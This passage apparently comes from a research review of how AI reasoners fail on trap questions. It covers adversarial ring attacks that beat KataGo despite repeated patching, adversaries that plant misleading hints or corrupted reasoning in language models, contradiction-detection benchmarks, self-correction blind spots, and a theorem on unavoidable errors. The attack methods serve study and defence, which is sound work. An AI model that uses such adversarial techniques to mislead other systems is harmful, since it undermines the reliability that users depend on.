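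Gemini 2.5 Pro used over 2,000 tokens on average but recognised only 22% of the unanswerable questions. The open model GPT-OSS-120B recognised between 12% and 16%, and raising its reasoning effort made no clear difference.

The scoring of some other prompts is open to dispute. In one category, the only correct response is to state that the question needs no answer, so a model fails if it politely answers. GPT-4o-mini graded the responses, and its grades on the human responses matched those of Bamgbose and colleagues 85% of the time.

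### Can patching end the problem? The case of Go

The board game Go is a good test of whether developers can remove traps one by one. Go programs are far better than any human player, the rules are exact, and opponents normally look for weaknesses. Even so, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attacking program that beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in more than 97% of games, with KataGo searching deeply enough to be superhuman. The attacker loses to amateurs, and training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

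Players capture stones in Go by surrounding them. The attacker gets KataGo, a Go program, to form a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then surrounds the ring, which KataGo wrongly judges to be safe. Human experts have copied this strategy to beat several superhuman programs, but a novice can easily be taught to defend against it.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, studied three defences. In the first, KataGo's developer had added examples of the ring attack to its training. In the second, the researchers trained another version of KataGo over nine rounds, alternating between attacker and defender. The third was a new Go program they built on a transformer, in case the weakness came from KataGo's type of neural network. They then trained new attackers against each defended program. The "visits" in the table measure how much the defender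 searches before each move, and 64 are enough to make KataGo superhuman.

| Defended program | New attack | Defender's visits | Games won by attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Tricks KataGo into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
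| After nine rounds | Long ring | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer program | Ring in a crowded position | 65,536 | 78% |

Each defence worked against the attacks it was trained on. After nine rounds, for example, the defender lost only a few percent of its games against earlier attackers, but 81% against a new attacker trained with less than 5% as much computing power. The defence did make attacks harder, since the new attacker won only 4% of games when the defender searched with 4,096 visits. But most of the successful new attacks were still variations on the ring that differed in ways that hardly matter to a human, and the defended programs did not treat them as the same threat.

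Tseng and colleagues think that training on a much larger variety of attacks might still work. Their nine rounds took a lot of computing power because finding the attacks required 18 times as much as learning to resist them. They also suggest other training methods, since KataGo learns mainly by playing against itself and may never explore such positions. Three reasonable defences failed in their tests, but a better one might succeed.

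### Does training against traps carry over to new ones?

The results so far are more encouraging for language models. Zhang and colleagues found that training Qwen3-4B with misleading hints improved its performance even on problems without hints. Its average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 47.8% to 58.0%. Two standard reinforcement learning methods reached 52.1% and 53.7% with the same training budget.

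As in Go, however, the model learned to resist a fixed set of hints, while an adversary that adapted kept finding new ones that worked. The researchers counted the training steps in which hints lowered the model's accuracy by more than five percentage points. With a fixed set of hints written by Gemini 3 Flash, the share of such steps fell from 3.9% in the first half of training to 1.0% in the second. When the hint-writer continued to learn, the share rose from 18.4% to 20.4%.

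Some of the resistance carried over to other kinds of distraction. Accuracy on the hard version of MATH-Perturb rose from 73.9% to 79.1%. The loss of accuracy caused by irrelevant text fell from 9.4 to 4.9 on the study's measure for general-knowledge questions, but did not improve for school mathematics. These comparisons did not include the models that had received ordinary reinforcement learning on the same budget, so part of the gain may come from extra training in general rather than from the hints.

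Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play*, planted errors in the chain of thought itself. They took one of the model's correct solutions to a problem it had solved in all four attempts. The same model, acting as attacker, replaced about a tenth of the solution with a plausible but misleading passage. The model then had to continue from there and reach the right answer.

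At first the model almost never recovered, so reinforcement learning had too few successes to reward. The researchers therefore showed the model the correct and corrupted passages side by side and had it write a short repair. They then trained it to produce that repair when it saw only the corrupted passage. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, in percent.

| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
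| Reach the right answer after GPT-5 corrupts the chain of thought | 14.7 | 98.7 |
| Find and explain the first error in a mathematics solution | 18.2 | 95.1 |
| Find and explain the first error in a coding solution | 13.5 | 91.6 |
| Answer altered common-sense questions | 22.1 | 96.3 |
| Correct its own wrong answers | 4.2 | 10.7 |

The first row is good evidence that the training carried over to a new attacker, because GPT-5 wasn't used to train this version. Without the practice repairs, the score reached only 44.4%. But the model improved much less on its own mistakes (last row). It often makes those on problems it can't solve, whereas planted errors interrupt solutions it could otherwise have completed.

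The size of these gains calls for some caution. Except for the last row, the tests mainly used problems that a model had already solved in all four attempts, so they don't measure performance on problems at the edge of its ability. The starting scores are also surprisingly low. Before training, the model correctly answered only 22.1% of the mildly altered common-sense questions, although it could reliably answer the originals. Distracting text did far less damage to a smaller model from the same family in Zhang and colleagues' tests, although the distractions were different. Li and colleagues also used only models with up to eight billion parameters.

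The main tests in both studies used traps from sources that had not been trained against the finished model. The defended Go programs also did well on that kind of test, but they failed when Tseng and colleagues froze them and trained a new attacker to find their remaining weaknesses. The language-model studies therefore show that resistance can extend to traps the model has not seen, but they don't show how well it would withstand an attacker trained against the finished model.

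### Do traps show that a model does not reason?

People also fail problems like these. Many give the wrong answer to the original bat-and-ball puzzle, and most answers to the misleading problems of Johnson-Laird and colleagues were wrong. We do not conclude that people cannot reason, so similar failures are not enough to show that the models do not reason at all, as some critics conclude. Song and colleagues trace some of the models' biases to human writing and to the human raters whose preferences guide training. If they are right, people and models should be misled by some of the same problems.

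Failure rates on trap questions also overstate how often models fail in everyday use, because of how the questions were chosen. Suppose a model correctly answers 98% of 50,000 generated questions. On a benchmark made from its 1,000 failures, it would score near zero if it repeated its mistakes. Wu and colleagues therefore say that SaliTrap is meant to expose weaknesses, not to estimate how often they occur in everyday use. Choosing questions this way can also distort comparisons between models, since the questions one model gets wrong will probably be hardest for models similar to it.

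Some newer models handle old traps better than their predecessors, but others don't. Claude Opus rose from 44.5% to 54.8% on SaliTrap between versions 4.6 and 4.7, and GPT rose from 41.2% to 45.5% between 5.4 and 5.5, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worse than the much older R1. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 date from April 2026, and models released since then may score higher. Song and colleagues describe a similar pattern in tests of whether a model can work out what another person believes. GPT-3 largely failed these tests, while later models such as GPT-4o and o1-mini pass many of the standard versions but can still fail when someone slightly changes the story.

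Proofs may show that some kinds of reasoner must fail on certain inputs. If so, the existence of traps is even weaker evidence about whether a system reasons. How the system responds after someone points out the catch is more informative. A novice who learns how the ring attack works in Go can defend against a larger ring or one in a crowded position. KataGo plays Go better than any human, but after training on many examples of the attack, it still lost to new variations. This is strong evidence that it had not learned the general rule for when a ring of stones is safe. To test a language model in a similar way, someone could explain why the car has to be at the car wash, then ask about taking a bicycle to a repair shop around the corner.

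## Whether models notice contradictions and their own errors

Somebody has to spot a model's mistake before pointing it out. When nobody is checking, the model has to notice the mistake itself, and premise 4 of the argument for worry is that it may not.

A model might have to notice three kinds of problem. The premises in a prompt may contradict one another, in which case the model can see all the conflicting statements. The model may write a wrong step in its chain of thought, which it can see but has to recognise as wrong. Or its answer may contradict one it gave in another conversation, which it cannot see unless somebody shows it.

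### A contradiction in the middle of a chain

Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, gave sixteen open models three kinds of problem. The first was a plain chain of if-then rules, between 1 and 128 steps long. The second was a four-step chain mixed with up to 128 irrelevant rules. The third was a five-step chain with a premise that contradicted the middle of it. With letters in place of the study's random names, a problem of the third kind looks like this:

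- If A then B. If B then C. If C then D. If D then E. If E then F.
- A is true.
- C is false.
- Is F true? Answer True, False or Indeterminate.

Modus ponens leads from A to B and from B to C, but the premises also state that C is false. A model that keeps following the rules will reach D, E and F and answer "True". The conflict involves four premises: A, the first two rules and the denial of C. Any three of them can be true together, so a model has to derive C to find the conflict and cannot find it by looking for two premises that contradict each other.

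The benchmark accepts only "Indeterminate" as the correct answer. This is sensible, because a careful reader would give up one of the premises, and whether F still follows depends on which one. But it is a convention, since in classical logic contradictory premises entail every statement, including both F and its negation.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six of the nine reasoning models and for the instruction-tuned models, which developers train to follow instructions and answer briefly. The contradictory premise came either before or after the chain.

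| Model | 128-step chain | Contradiction before | Contradiction after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven instruction-tuned models | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 100 | 75 | 70 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 70 | 55 | 90 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 95 | 50 | 85 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 95 | 50 | 75 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100 | 25 | 60 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 100 | 10 | 5 |

The instruction-tuned models failed completely on contradictions, while the reasoning models sometimes succeeded. Size did not help the instruction-tuned models. In a longer run with more irrelevant rules, Mistral Small (24 billion parameters) gave one correct answer in 320 attempts, and Gemma 3 (27 billion) gave none.

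R1-Distill-Llama-8B had the worst score on the longest chain but one of the best on contradictions, so a model can handle contradictions well even if it does poorly on long chains. Several small reasoning models did better when the contradiction came last, just before the question, but two of the larger ones did better when it came first. Each contradiction figure in the table is based on only 20 problems, so small differences mean little.

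### Why a wrong "True" is hard to interpret

The prompt described each model as a "flawless logical reasoning engine" and required it to finish with one of the three words. It included no instruction to answer "Indeterminate" if the premises conflicted. A model could therefore notice the conflict and still answer "True", since the rules do lead to F. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that their results cannot establish whether a model detected the contradiction.

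A second weakness of the test is that the correct answer was "True" for every problem of the first two kinds and "Indeterminate" for every problem of the third. A model that always answered "True" would score 100%, 100% and 0%, as Gemma 3 did. The perfect scores on 128-step chains are therefore weak evidence that the instruction-tuned models can follow 128 steps. These models could also write only 128 tokens, while the reasoning models could write several thousand, which may explain some of the reasoning models' advantage.

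Even an answer of "Indeterminate" does not prove that a model noticed the conflict. A model might simply accept "C is false", infer that the rule from C to D no longer applies, and conclude that F is undetermined. It would get full credit without ever deriving C. Reading the chains of thought could distinguish these cases, but Islam and colleagues leave that for future work.

*Conflict-Aware Fusion* reports that three small models (BERT, TinyLlama and a Qwen2 model with 1.5 billion parameters) fell from 100% accuracy to 0% when the researchers added a contradictory fact. The researchers call this "logic inertia", meaning that a model keeps following a familiar line of deduction after the premises no longer support it.

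In their main example, Anne is green or blue, and both green people and blue people are cold. Under further rules, cold people are rough, rough people are young and young people are nice. The model has to say whether Anne is cold, rough, young and nice, and all four answers are "True". The researchers then add that Anne is either not cold or not nice, which contradicts the earlier facts and rules.

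The key now marks "False" as the correct answer to all four questions, but the premises still support "True" at least as well. A model that always answered "True" would again go from 100% to 0%. Logic inertia may well be real, but these scores do not distinguish it from a habit of answering "True".

### Telling the model that premises may conflict

Lin and colleagues removed the ambiguity about what to answer by telling the models in the prompt to answer "INCONSISTENT" if they detected contradictory information. They used the fictional map on which each place's position depends on the previous one, but gave the models directions that could not all be true. The table shows the success rates on 380 such questions alongside the same models' error rates on a consistent chain of directions. All figures are percentages.

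| Model | Wrong on a consistent chain | Recognised a contradictory one |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 3.2 | 98.95 |
| o1-mini | 6.3 | 91.32 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.7 | 58.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.3 | 38.16 |
| GPT-4o | 72.7 | 15.00 |

The models that were good at adding up the distances were also good at spotting the contradictions. A model can't tell that a set of distances is contradictory unless it adds them correctly, so GPT-4o's 15% may reflect bad arithmetic as much as a failure to look for conflicts.

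The clearer instruction probably doesn't explain o4-mini's near-perfect score on its own, because two small models took both tests and did worse on this one. R1-Distill-Llama-8B recognised 31% of the contradictory maps, compared with 73% of the contradictory chains in the study by Islam and colleagues. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B recognised 41% of the maps and 63% of the chains. Evidently, the arithmetic lowered their scores by more than any benefit from the clearer instruction.

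Lin and colleagues report success rates only for contradictory maps. A model that answered "INCONSISTENT" to everything would score 100%, so we also need to know how often o4-mini calls a consistent map inconsistent. But o4-mini correctly answered nearly all the questions about consistent maps, so it can evidently do the calculation needed for the check. If it rarely mislabels consistent maps, its result is hard to reconcile with the claim in *Conflict-Aware Fusion* that failure to resolve conflicting premises is a structural limitation of current models.

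### Finding the first wrong step

For errors in reasoning, the usual starting point is *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023). *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) summarises Huang et al.'s main finding, that models often replaced correct answers with incorrect ones when they reviewed their answers without outside help. Tyen and colleagues then found that models could repair an error if told where it was, but had trouble finding the first wrong step themselves.

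Neither study covered reasoning models, so von Recum and colleagues gave some the test that Tyen and colleagues designed. The model reads a chain of thought and has to identify the first incorrect step. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The two middle columns show versions of one Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters.

| Subject of the chain of thought | GPT-4 | Qwen3, no reasoning | Qwen3, reasoning | o3 |
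|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing brackets in the right order | 17.1 | 15.2 | 38.1 | 88.7 |
| Working out an order from clues | 40.7 | 57.2 | 76.8 | 82.7 |
| Arithmetic in several steps | 44.0 | 76.0 | 76.4 | 91.0 |
| Tracking objects that people swap | 62.3 | 82.9 | 83.8 | 92.0 |
| Sorting words | 35.0 | 2.8 | 50.8 | 64.3 |

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did far better than GPT-4 on every task. The Qwen3 results suggest that reasoning explains only part of such gains, because the reasoning version was much better than the version without reasoning on three tasks but about the same on arithmetic and object tracking. Even o3 failed to find the first wrong step in more than a third of the word-sorting chains, although checking alphabetical order takes no special knowledge.

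### Errors planted in a model's own reasoning

Finding an error on request is easier than noticing one unprompted while solving a problem. To test whether models notice errors unprompted, von Recum and colleagues took correct chains of thought from nine open reasoning models, interrupted each chain at one of five points and damaged it there. The model that had written the chain then continued from the damaged version eight times. The researchers counted it as having recovered if at least five attempts reached the right answer.

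In one problem, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number N gives a result 12 less than nine times N, so 500 + N = 9N − 12 and N is 64. The researchers inserted the false claim that putting a 5 in front of any two-digit number gives a result 10 more than nine times the number. A model with 14 billion parameters continued, "Wait, no, that's not quite right", and returned to the equation in the problem.

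Most models recovered almost every time in mathematics, science and logic. Damage near the start of the reasoning did more harm than damage near the end. The strongest models still got over 99% right after five successive wrong steps, with some of their own reasoning between one wrong step and the next.

Recovery depended mainly on which model continued the damaged reasoning chain. When the damage came 30% of the way through, the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, recovered in 65% of cases and the 32-billion-parameter QwQ in 99%. When each model continued the other's damaged chains, QwQ recovered in 97% of cases and the small model in 67%.

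Expressions of doubt seem to play a part in this. A classifier found doubt in about 15% of sentences in undamaged chains. The share rose sharply after an insertion, then returned to normal within about five sentences. Accuracy fell most consistently when another model paraphrased the chain so far, which introduced no errors and kept the meaning but removed most of the hesitation. The original model then continued in the same assertive style, with doubt in under 8% of sentences, and usually stopped sooner.

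But doubt alone does not ensure recovery. Adding "Wait" after an early inserted digression on another subject raised recovery on logic problems by about 20 percentage points. Adding it after an inserted wrong step or false fact raised recovery by about one point at most, perhaps because the models already recovered from most of these errors.

These recovery rates probably overstate how well the models notice errors. All nine models had already solved these problems, and another model wrote the false statements, so a change in style may have made them easier to spot. A correct final answer also doesn't show that a model noticed the error, because the model may have ignored the inserted step and solved the problem again.

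Insertions meant to mislead a model can do much more damage. Before its extra training, Qwen3-8B rarely recovered from the passages that GPT-5 corrupted for this purpose in the study by Li and colleagues. By contrast, many of the insertions that von Recum and colleagues used were just noise.

### The self-correction blind spot

A model may be able to recognize an error and still leave it uncorrected in its own answer. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested for this by placing the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's reply, as if the model had written it. In the second case, the model had to continue the reply.

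Tsui asked a model for the sum of 1 and 1 and supplied the answer 3. The model corrected this to 2 when the 3 was in the user's message, but when the 3 was in the model's own reply, it ended the reply without correcting the error. Since the model gave the right sum in the first case, a lack of knowledge can't explain the second.

Tsui measures the gap as follows:

blind spot = 1 − (success with the model's "own" error ÷ success with the user's error)

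A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its rate of right answers falls when an error appears to be its own rather than the user's. For example, a model that reaches the right answer in 60% of cases when the error is the user's and 15% when it appears to be its own has a blind spot of 75%. The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 models that do not reason before answering. Claude Sonnet 4's was 41.4%.

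Reasoning models were only slightly worse, if at all, at correcting errors presented as their own than errors presented as the user's. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's reasoning did slightly better with its "own" errors. It answered 91.6% of school mathematics problems correctly, compared with 88.9% when the errors were presented as the user's.

However, a model can have a small blind spot and still fail to correct many errors. On harder problems, the eight-billion-parameter version had a blind spot close to zero, but it reached the right answer in only 49% of cases, whether the error seemed to be its own or someone else's.

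Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. People who write example answers for training usually write them without false starts. Tsui counted words such as "wait", "but" and "hmm" in several training datasets. A typical example contained none in the ordinary datasets, but between 30 and 170 in those generated by reasoning models.

To test this explanation, Tsui trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,306 examples of such reasoning. Its blind spot shrank by 76% on math tests, although over 98% of the examples were not about math. The model had apparently learned a habit of checking its work rather than new mathematical knowledge.

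Adding "Wait" after the error also shrank the average blind spot by 89.3%, without any training. With its reasoning switched off, Qwen3-32B reached the right answer in only 4.5% of cases after an error presented as its own. Adding "Wait" raised this to 79.3%, and switching reasoning on raised it to 89.4%. Much of reasoning models' advantage on this test therefore seems to come from a readiness to reconsider, which the other models could also show when prompted.

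### Errors that nobody planted

The 64.5% figure does not measure how often models overlook their real mistakes. Tsui also collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, then showed each model its own errors as if they came from the user. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. They could recognise these mistakes but had let them through. We can't tell whether they lacked the knowledge to catch the rest or failed to use it.

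This fits the results of Li and colleagues, whose training helped Qwen3-8B much less with its own mistakes than with planted ones. But comparing the two kinds of error somewhat understates models' ability to catch their own mistakes, because any mistake a model notices while working never reaches the final answer. The collections of uncorrected errors therefore contain only the ones that got past the model's checks.

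The 2023 conclusion that language models cannot self-correct is partly out of date. Reasoning models now find errors in finished chains of reasoning much more reliably, and they recover from most errors planted in their reasoning without being told to look for them. There is far less evidence that they catch the errors that survive into their own answers, which are the ones users have to worry about.

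### Missing steps are harder to notice than contradictions

An argument can also go wrong by leaving something out. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether people and models notice this and other errors. They took sound chains of thought about moral scenarios, each made up of a picture and a short text, and removed an important step, introduced a contradiction or added an invented detail. Each of 800 people saw one chain and said whether it contained a factual or logical error. Six models that can process images did a similar task. The table shows how often each group noticed the error, in percent.

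| Change to the chain | People | Six models |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 69.0 | 70–94 |
| Invented detail | 66.3 | 50–88 |
| Missing step | 39.4 | 30–68 |

People also reported an error in 15.5% of the chains that had none, so some of the 39.4% were probably guesses. The models' verdicts on missing steps were often wrong and also unreliable. In five repeats of the test on a smaller set, the models caught the contradictions every time but caught only 42% of the missing steps at least once.

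Park and colleagues suggest that missing steps are harder to notice than contradictions because the reader has no conflicting statements to point to. A model catches more missing steps when asked to look for them, but it also reports gaps in sound arguments. With a general prompt, the model caught 31% of missing steps. With a prompt that listed the types of error, it caught 79% and wrongly flagged 20% of sound reasoning chains. With a prompt that asked specifically about omissions, it caught 90% and wrongly flagged 50%.

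Some of these "errors" may be reasonable shortcuts. All arguments leave out steps that seem obvious, and moral reasoning has no exact rule for which steps a writer may skip. Logic puzzles are stricter, because a conclusion either follows from the stated rules or doesn't. *Conflict-Aware Fusion* includes a test that deletes a rule a conclusion depends on. Its best model, trained to check the premises before deducing anything, scored 100% on contradictory premises but 73.5% when a rule was missing. The contradiction score depends on the questionable answer key, but the missing-rule score shows that the model still sometimes drew conclusions that no longer followed.

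Missing steps are also common. Park and colleagues had GPT-5.2 examine reasoning chains that the six models had written without interference, and it found omissions in roughly 56–68% of them. Two human reviewers agreed with 92% of its judgments on a sample. The exact rate is uncertain because models and people judge omissions least reliably.

Adding confident phrases such as "it is evident that" reduced the share of people who reported an error from 47.0% to 40.5%. Models similarly lost accuracy when a paraphrase removed the hesitation from their chains of thought. A polished argument thus seems to get less scrutiny from both people and models.

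### Conflicts between conversations

A model works from the text it is given. If it tells one user that a painting is older than a poem and tells another that the poem is older, neither conversation contains a contradiction for it to find. The comparison prompts that Lin and colleagues used required reasoning with "no conflicting statements", but the models' answers still formed loops because each comparison was a separate query. In that study, as in the tests of swapped questions and judge models, the researchers' software, rather than the models, found the conflicts.

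To do the same, a user or developer would have to save the answers with the exact questions, then put them into a common form, so that "the poem came later" and "the painting is older" count as the same claim. They would also have to check the whole collection, not just pairs, because a loop can run through three or more conversations. A program can find such loops by drawing arrows between items, as Lin and colleagues did, though checking richer kinds of claim can take far more computing power.

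Before calling two answers contradictory, researchers need to check that the questions had the same meaning and that the conflict is stable. "Is this dose safe?" can have different correct answers for an adult and a child, and the details that matter may be many messages earlier. Models usually generate text partly at random, so a single odd answer may not recur. For this reason, Arcuschin and colleagues asked each question ten times before counting a pair of answers as contradictory.

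Putting both answers into a single prompt turns them into conflicting premises, which some reasoning models are good at detecting. Tsui's results suggest that models that do not reason before answering would be more likely to criticise an old answer if it appeared in the user's message than if it appeared as their own words. This could also help when one model checks another's work, since the checker receives the answer as somebody else's.

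A model that recognises the conflict still has to work out which answer to reject, and the contradiction alone doesn't determine that. A correction in one conversation also doesn't change the model's weights, so the model can give the same two answers to the next two users unless a developer retrains it or an application copies the correction into later prompts.

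## What can be proved about reasoners that must answer consistently

Experiments show how particular models behave, and newer models may do better, but a mathematical proof can show that some failures will remain however good models become. In *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024) prove five connected results, which they call the Consistent Reasoning Paradox. The results concern collections of simple arithmetic problems in which each problem has many equivalent wordings.

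1. If someone picks one wording of each problem, there is a program that answers all of these correctly. It never gives a wrong answer to any other wording, though it may run forever without answering.
2. Any program that answers every wording gets infinitely many of them wrong.
3. No program that always gives a verdict can reliably tell which of those answers are wrong, even with a correct answer to compare them with.
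4. Some correct answers have no proof that they are correct.
5. There is a program that never gives a wrong answer to any wording, as long as it may answer "I don't know" when a set time runs out.

Bastounis and colleagues conclude that a machine with human-like intelligence must also have human-like fallibility. How much the results support this depends on the definitions of "problem" and "wording".

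### Choosing between two drugs

In their main example, a patient needs a total dose of 1 from two drugs, which she receives one after the other at rates a₁ and a₂ per second. The task is to choose the durations x₁ and x₂ that make the treatment as short as possible:

minimise x₁ + x₂, subject to a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ = 1

With rates of 1/10 and 1/2, the best treatment uses only the second drug, for 2 seconds. The first drug alone would take 10 seconds, and half the dose from each would take 5 + 1 = 6 seconds. Whenever the rates differ, the faster drug alone is best. If both rates are 1/2, every split totaling 2 seconds is equally good.

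The formal theorem uses a slightly narrower collection, in which one rate is exactly 1/2 and the other ranges from 1/8 to 1/2. An answer counts as correct if it differs from an optimal treatment by at most a quarter of the total time.

When the rates are fractions, a short program can solve all these problems by comparing two numbers. The difficulty arises when the question describes each rate with a computer program. This idea comes from Alan Turing, who in 1936 called a number computable if a machine can write its decimal. In the theorem, the program receives a whole number n and prints a fraction within 2^−n of the rate. Many programs describe the same rate. For 1/2, one program could print 1/2 for every n, and another could print 1/2 − 2^−n. Two questions are equivalent wordings if their programs describe the same rates.

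Suppose both programs print 0.5 for every n up to 1,000. If the rates are equal, any split is right, but if one is even slightly lower, the only right answer is to use the other drug alone. Asking for more precision may not show which case holds, because the difference can always be smaller still. Reading the programs' code sometimes helps, but no method works for all programs.

### How a program can be right on one wording of each problem

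A cautious program can request the two rates at increasing precision until the printed values differ by more than 2 × 2^−n. Each value is off by at most 2^−n, so a larger gap means the true rates differ, and the program can choose the faster drug. If the programs print exactly 0.5 and 0.49, this happens at n = 8, where the threshold is about 0.008.

If the rates are equal, the comparison never ends. But the collection contains only one such problem, so a programmer can store its one chosen wording with the answer "drug 1 only". The program then answers every chosen wording correctly, and for any other wording it either answers correctly or gives no answer.

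Such a program exists mathematically, but perhaps nobody can write it, because the programmer has to know which of the chosen wordings describes equal rates and there is no general method for finding out.

### A question built from the AI's own program

The proof that errors are unavoidable uses an AI's own program to force an error. For any AI that always answers, one can write a second program, G, that asks the AI a dosage question and reads the reply. G returns 1 if the reply is close to "drug 2 only" and 2 otherwise.

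The two rates in the question depend on G. To print a rate at precision n, the rate's program runs G for n steps. If G has not finished by then, both programs print 1/2. If G finishes at step t, one of the rates is 1/2 − 4^−t. The values of 1/2 printed at precisions below t are still accurate enough, because 4^−t is smaller than their allowed error.

In the last step, G gives the AI this very question, which is possible because programs can refer to their own code.

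| AI's answer | Rate of drug 1 | Rate of drug 2 | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug 2 only | 1/2 | 1/2 − 4^−t | Drug 1 only |
| Anything else | 1/2 − 4^−t | 1/2 | Drug 2 only |
| None, because it runs forever | 1/2 | 1/2 | Any split |

Any answer the AI gives is wrong, even though it can read all the code in the question. If it works out its own answer and then switches, G gets the switched answer. If it tries to simulate itself completely, it never finishes.

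The AI must also fail on infinitely many questions. If it failed on only finitely many, a developer could add a list of corrections, and the corrected AI would always be right. But the same construction, applied to the corrected AI, gives a new question that it gets wrong. Patching therefore cannot remove every failure, as also seemed to be true of the Go programs. The construction needs only the AI's code, whereas the search programs collect trap problems by trial and error.

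Bastounis and colleagues also show how long the questions have to be. For any AI and any number N, they can write N questions that it gets wrong, each with

length ≤ length(AI) + ε + log N

The logarithm is to base 10, and ε is at most 3,300 characters of MATLAB code. A trillion failing questions can therefore each be written with at most 3,312 characters more than the AI's code. The AI's length appears in the formula because each question includes a copy of the AI's code. The N questions differ only in the number of drugs, and all the additional drugs have a rate of zero.

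### Why a checker cannot remove the errors

Bastounis and colleagues prove that any program that checks the AI's answers and always gives a verdict is itself wrong about infinitely many wordings. Giving the checker a correct answer does not help. Suppose the AI answers "drug 2 only" and the checker is given the correct answer "drug 1 only". If the rates are equal, the AI is also right, but if drug 1 is slightly faster, the AI is wrong. To tell these cases apart, the checker has to solve the original difficulty.

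Random guessing doesn't help either. Suppose a checker flips coins and has a better than even chance of being right on every wording. An ordinary program could run the checker on every sequence of one coin flip, then two, then three, until sequences with more than half of the total probability gave the same verdict. Only the right verdict could pass this mark, and it eventually would. The ordinary program would therefore always be right, which the researchers have already ruled out.

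They conclude that an AI cannot be "almost sure" of its answers and must be either certain or no better than a coin flip. This is too strong if it means confidence in the everyday sense. The proof rules out a checker that beats chance on *every* wording, but it is compatible with one that is right on 99.9% of the questions people actually ask.

### The "I don't know" function

We can make the cautious program reliable on every wording by giving it a time limit. If the printed rates have not moved far enough apart when time runs out, the program answers "I don't know". It never gives a wrong answer, and it can back each answer with a proof. A long enough limit always produces an answer if the rates differ, but if they are equal, the program answers "I don't know" however long it runs, even though any split would have been right.

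Bastounis and colleagues define the "I don't know" function of such a program as 1 for every wording it would eventually answer and 0 for every wording it would never answer. An observer can confirm a 1 by waiting for the answer, but waiting can never confirm a 0, because the answer might still come. So no program can sort all the wordings correctly into the two groups and always finish. A program that should eventually solve every problem with unequal rates has to try for a while and then give up.

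The time limit also affects consistency. With the earlier rates of 0.5 and 0.49 and a limit of n = 8, the cautious program answers if the second rate's program prints exactly 0.49. But the program for an equivalent wording may print 0.4939, which is accurate enough at that limit. The gap is then 0.0061, which is below the threshold, so the cautious program prints "I don't know". At n = 9 it would answer for both wordings.

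The formal definition of consistent reasoning requires a program that answers one wording of a question correctly to answer every equivalent wording correctly or say "I don't know". GPT-5.4 did not violate this definition when it answered a question about "all" or "some" correctly but abstained on its double negation. But those questions were short and contained no numbers described by programs, so the theorem does not show that the model had to abstain.

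### How far the theorem reaches

Bastounis and colleagues introduce consistent reasoning with the sentences "Tell me the time!" and "What is the time?", but the equivalent wordings in their proof are programs that compute the same numbers. The failures come from the difficulty of telling whether two such numbers are equal. The proof does not imply that a model must fail when a question changes to the passive voice or when a contrapositive replaces an if-then premise, so GPT-5.4-mini's failures on reworded questions must have had another cause.

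The length of the questions is another obstacle, because a language model's program includes its weights. A model with eight billion parameters, stored in two bytes each, takes up 16 gigabytes, so a question containing the whole model would have roughly 16 billion characters, far more than such a model can read at once. A model with a fixed input limit can also receive only finitely many questions, so it cannot fail on infinitely many.

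Bastounis and colleagues anticipate this objection. They argue that an AI as capable as humans must accept questions of any length, because a person with a scrollbar can name the last digit of the string 00…01 however long it is. But finding the last digit is much easier than working through billions of characters of code, which no person could do. They also point out that the question needs to include only the part of the AI's code that handles basic arithmetic, which could be short. This is true of conventional software, but a neural network may have no separate part for arithmetic to copy out.

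The theorem also assumes an AI is a program that always gives the same answer to the same question. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it may give G one answer and the user another. This is a weaker objection, because a developer can remove the randomness.

Even when the construction works, the error may be harmless. In the MATLAB version, t is the time in seconds that the AI and the code around it take to run. If t is ten, the two rates differ by 4^−10, or about one millionth. An AI that picks the slower drug makes a 2-second treatment about four millionths of a second longer. The answer counts as wrong only because the theorem requires a schedule close to the best one, and the two schedules look completely different. If the schedule only had to deliver almost the full dose in almost the shortest time, a program could always find one by measuring the rates precisely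 enough and picking the drug that seems faster.

The researchers also gave dosage problems to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Each got one problem right and another wrong, and even when it had a correct answer, it could not judge a different suggested one. These are a few examples from chatbots that are now old. The researchers cannot have built the questions from the chatbots' programs, which the companies keep secret, so the errors are weak evidence about the theorem.

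*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) builds on the theorem but does not apply it directly to language models, on the grounds that current models do not reason consistently in the required sense. The length of the questions and the way they describe numbers are better reasons for caution, since the proof of unavoidable errors covers every program that always answers, whether or not it is consistent.

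Ravikumar is right to separate the theorem's "I don't know" from the abstention developers can build today. A model can abstain when its estimated confidence is below, say, 90%. This may prevent many errors, but the model can still be confidently wrong, while the cautious program never is. He argues that the practical kind is rare partly because popular tests give no credit for it. On MMLU, which has four options per question, a blind guess scores a quarter of a point on average and an abstention scores nothing. He also cites a 2025 study in which training models to reason made them 24% worse on average at abstaining when they should, though that figure covers only two pairs of models.

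### What has to give way

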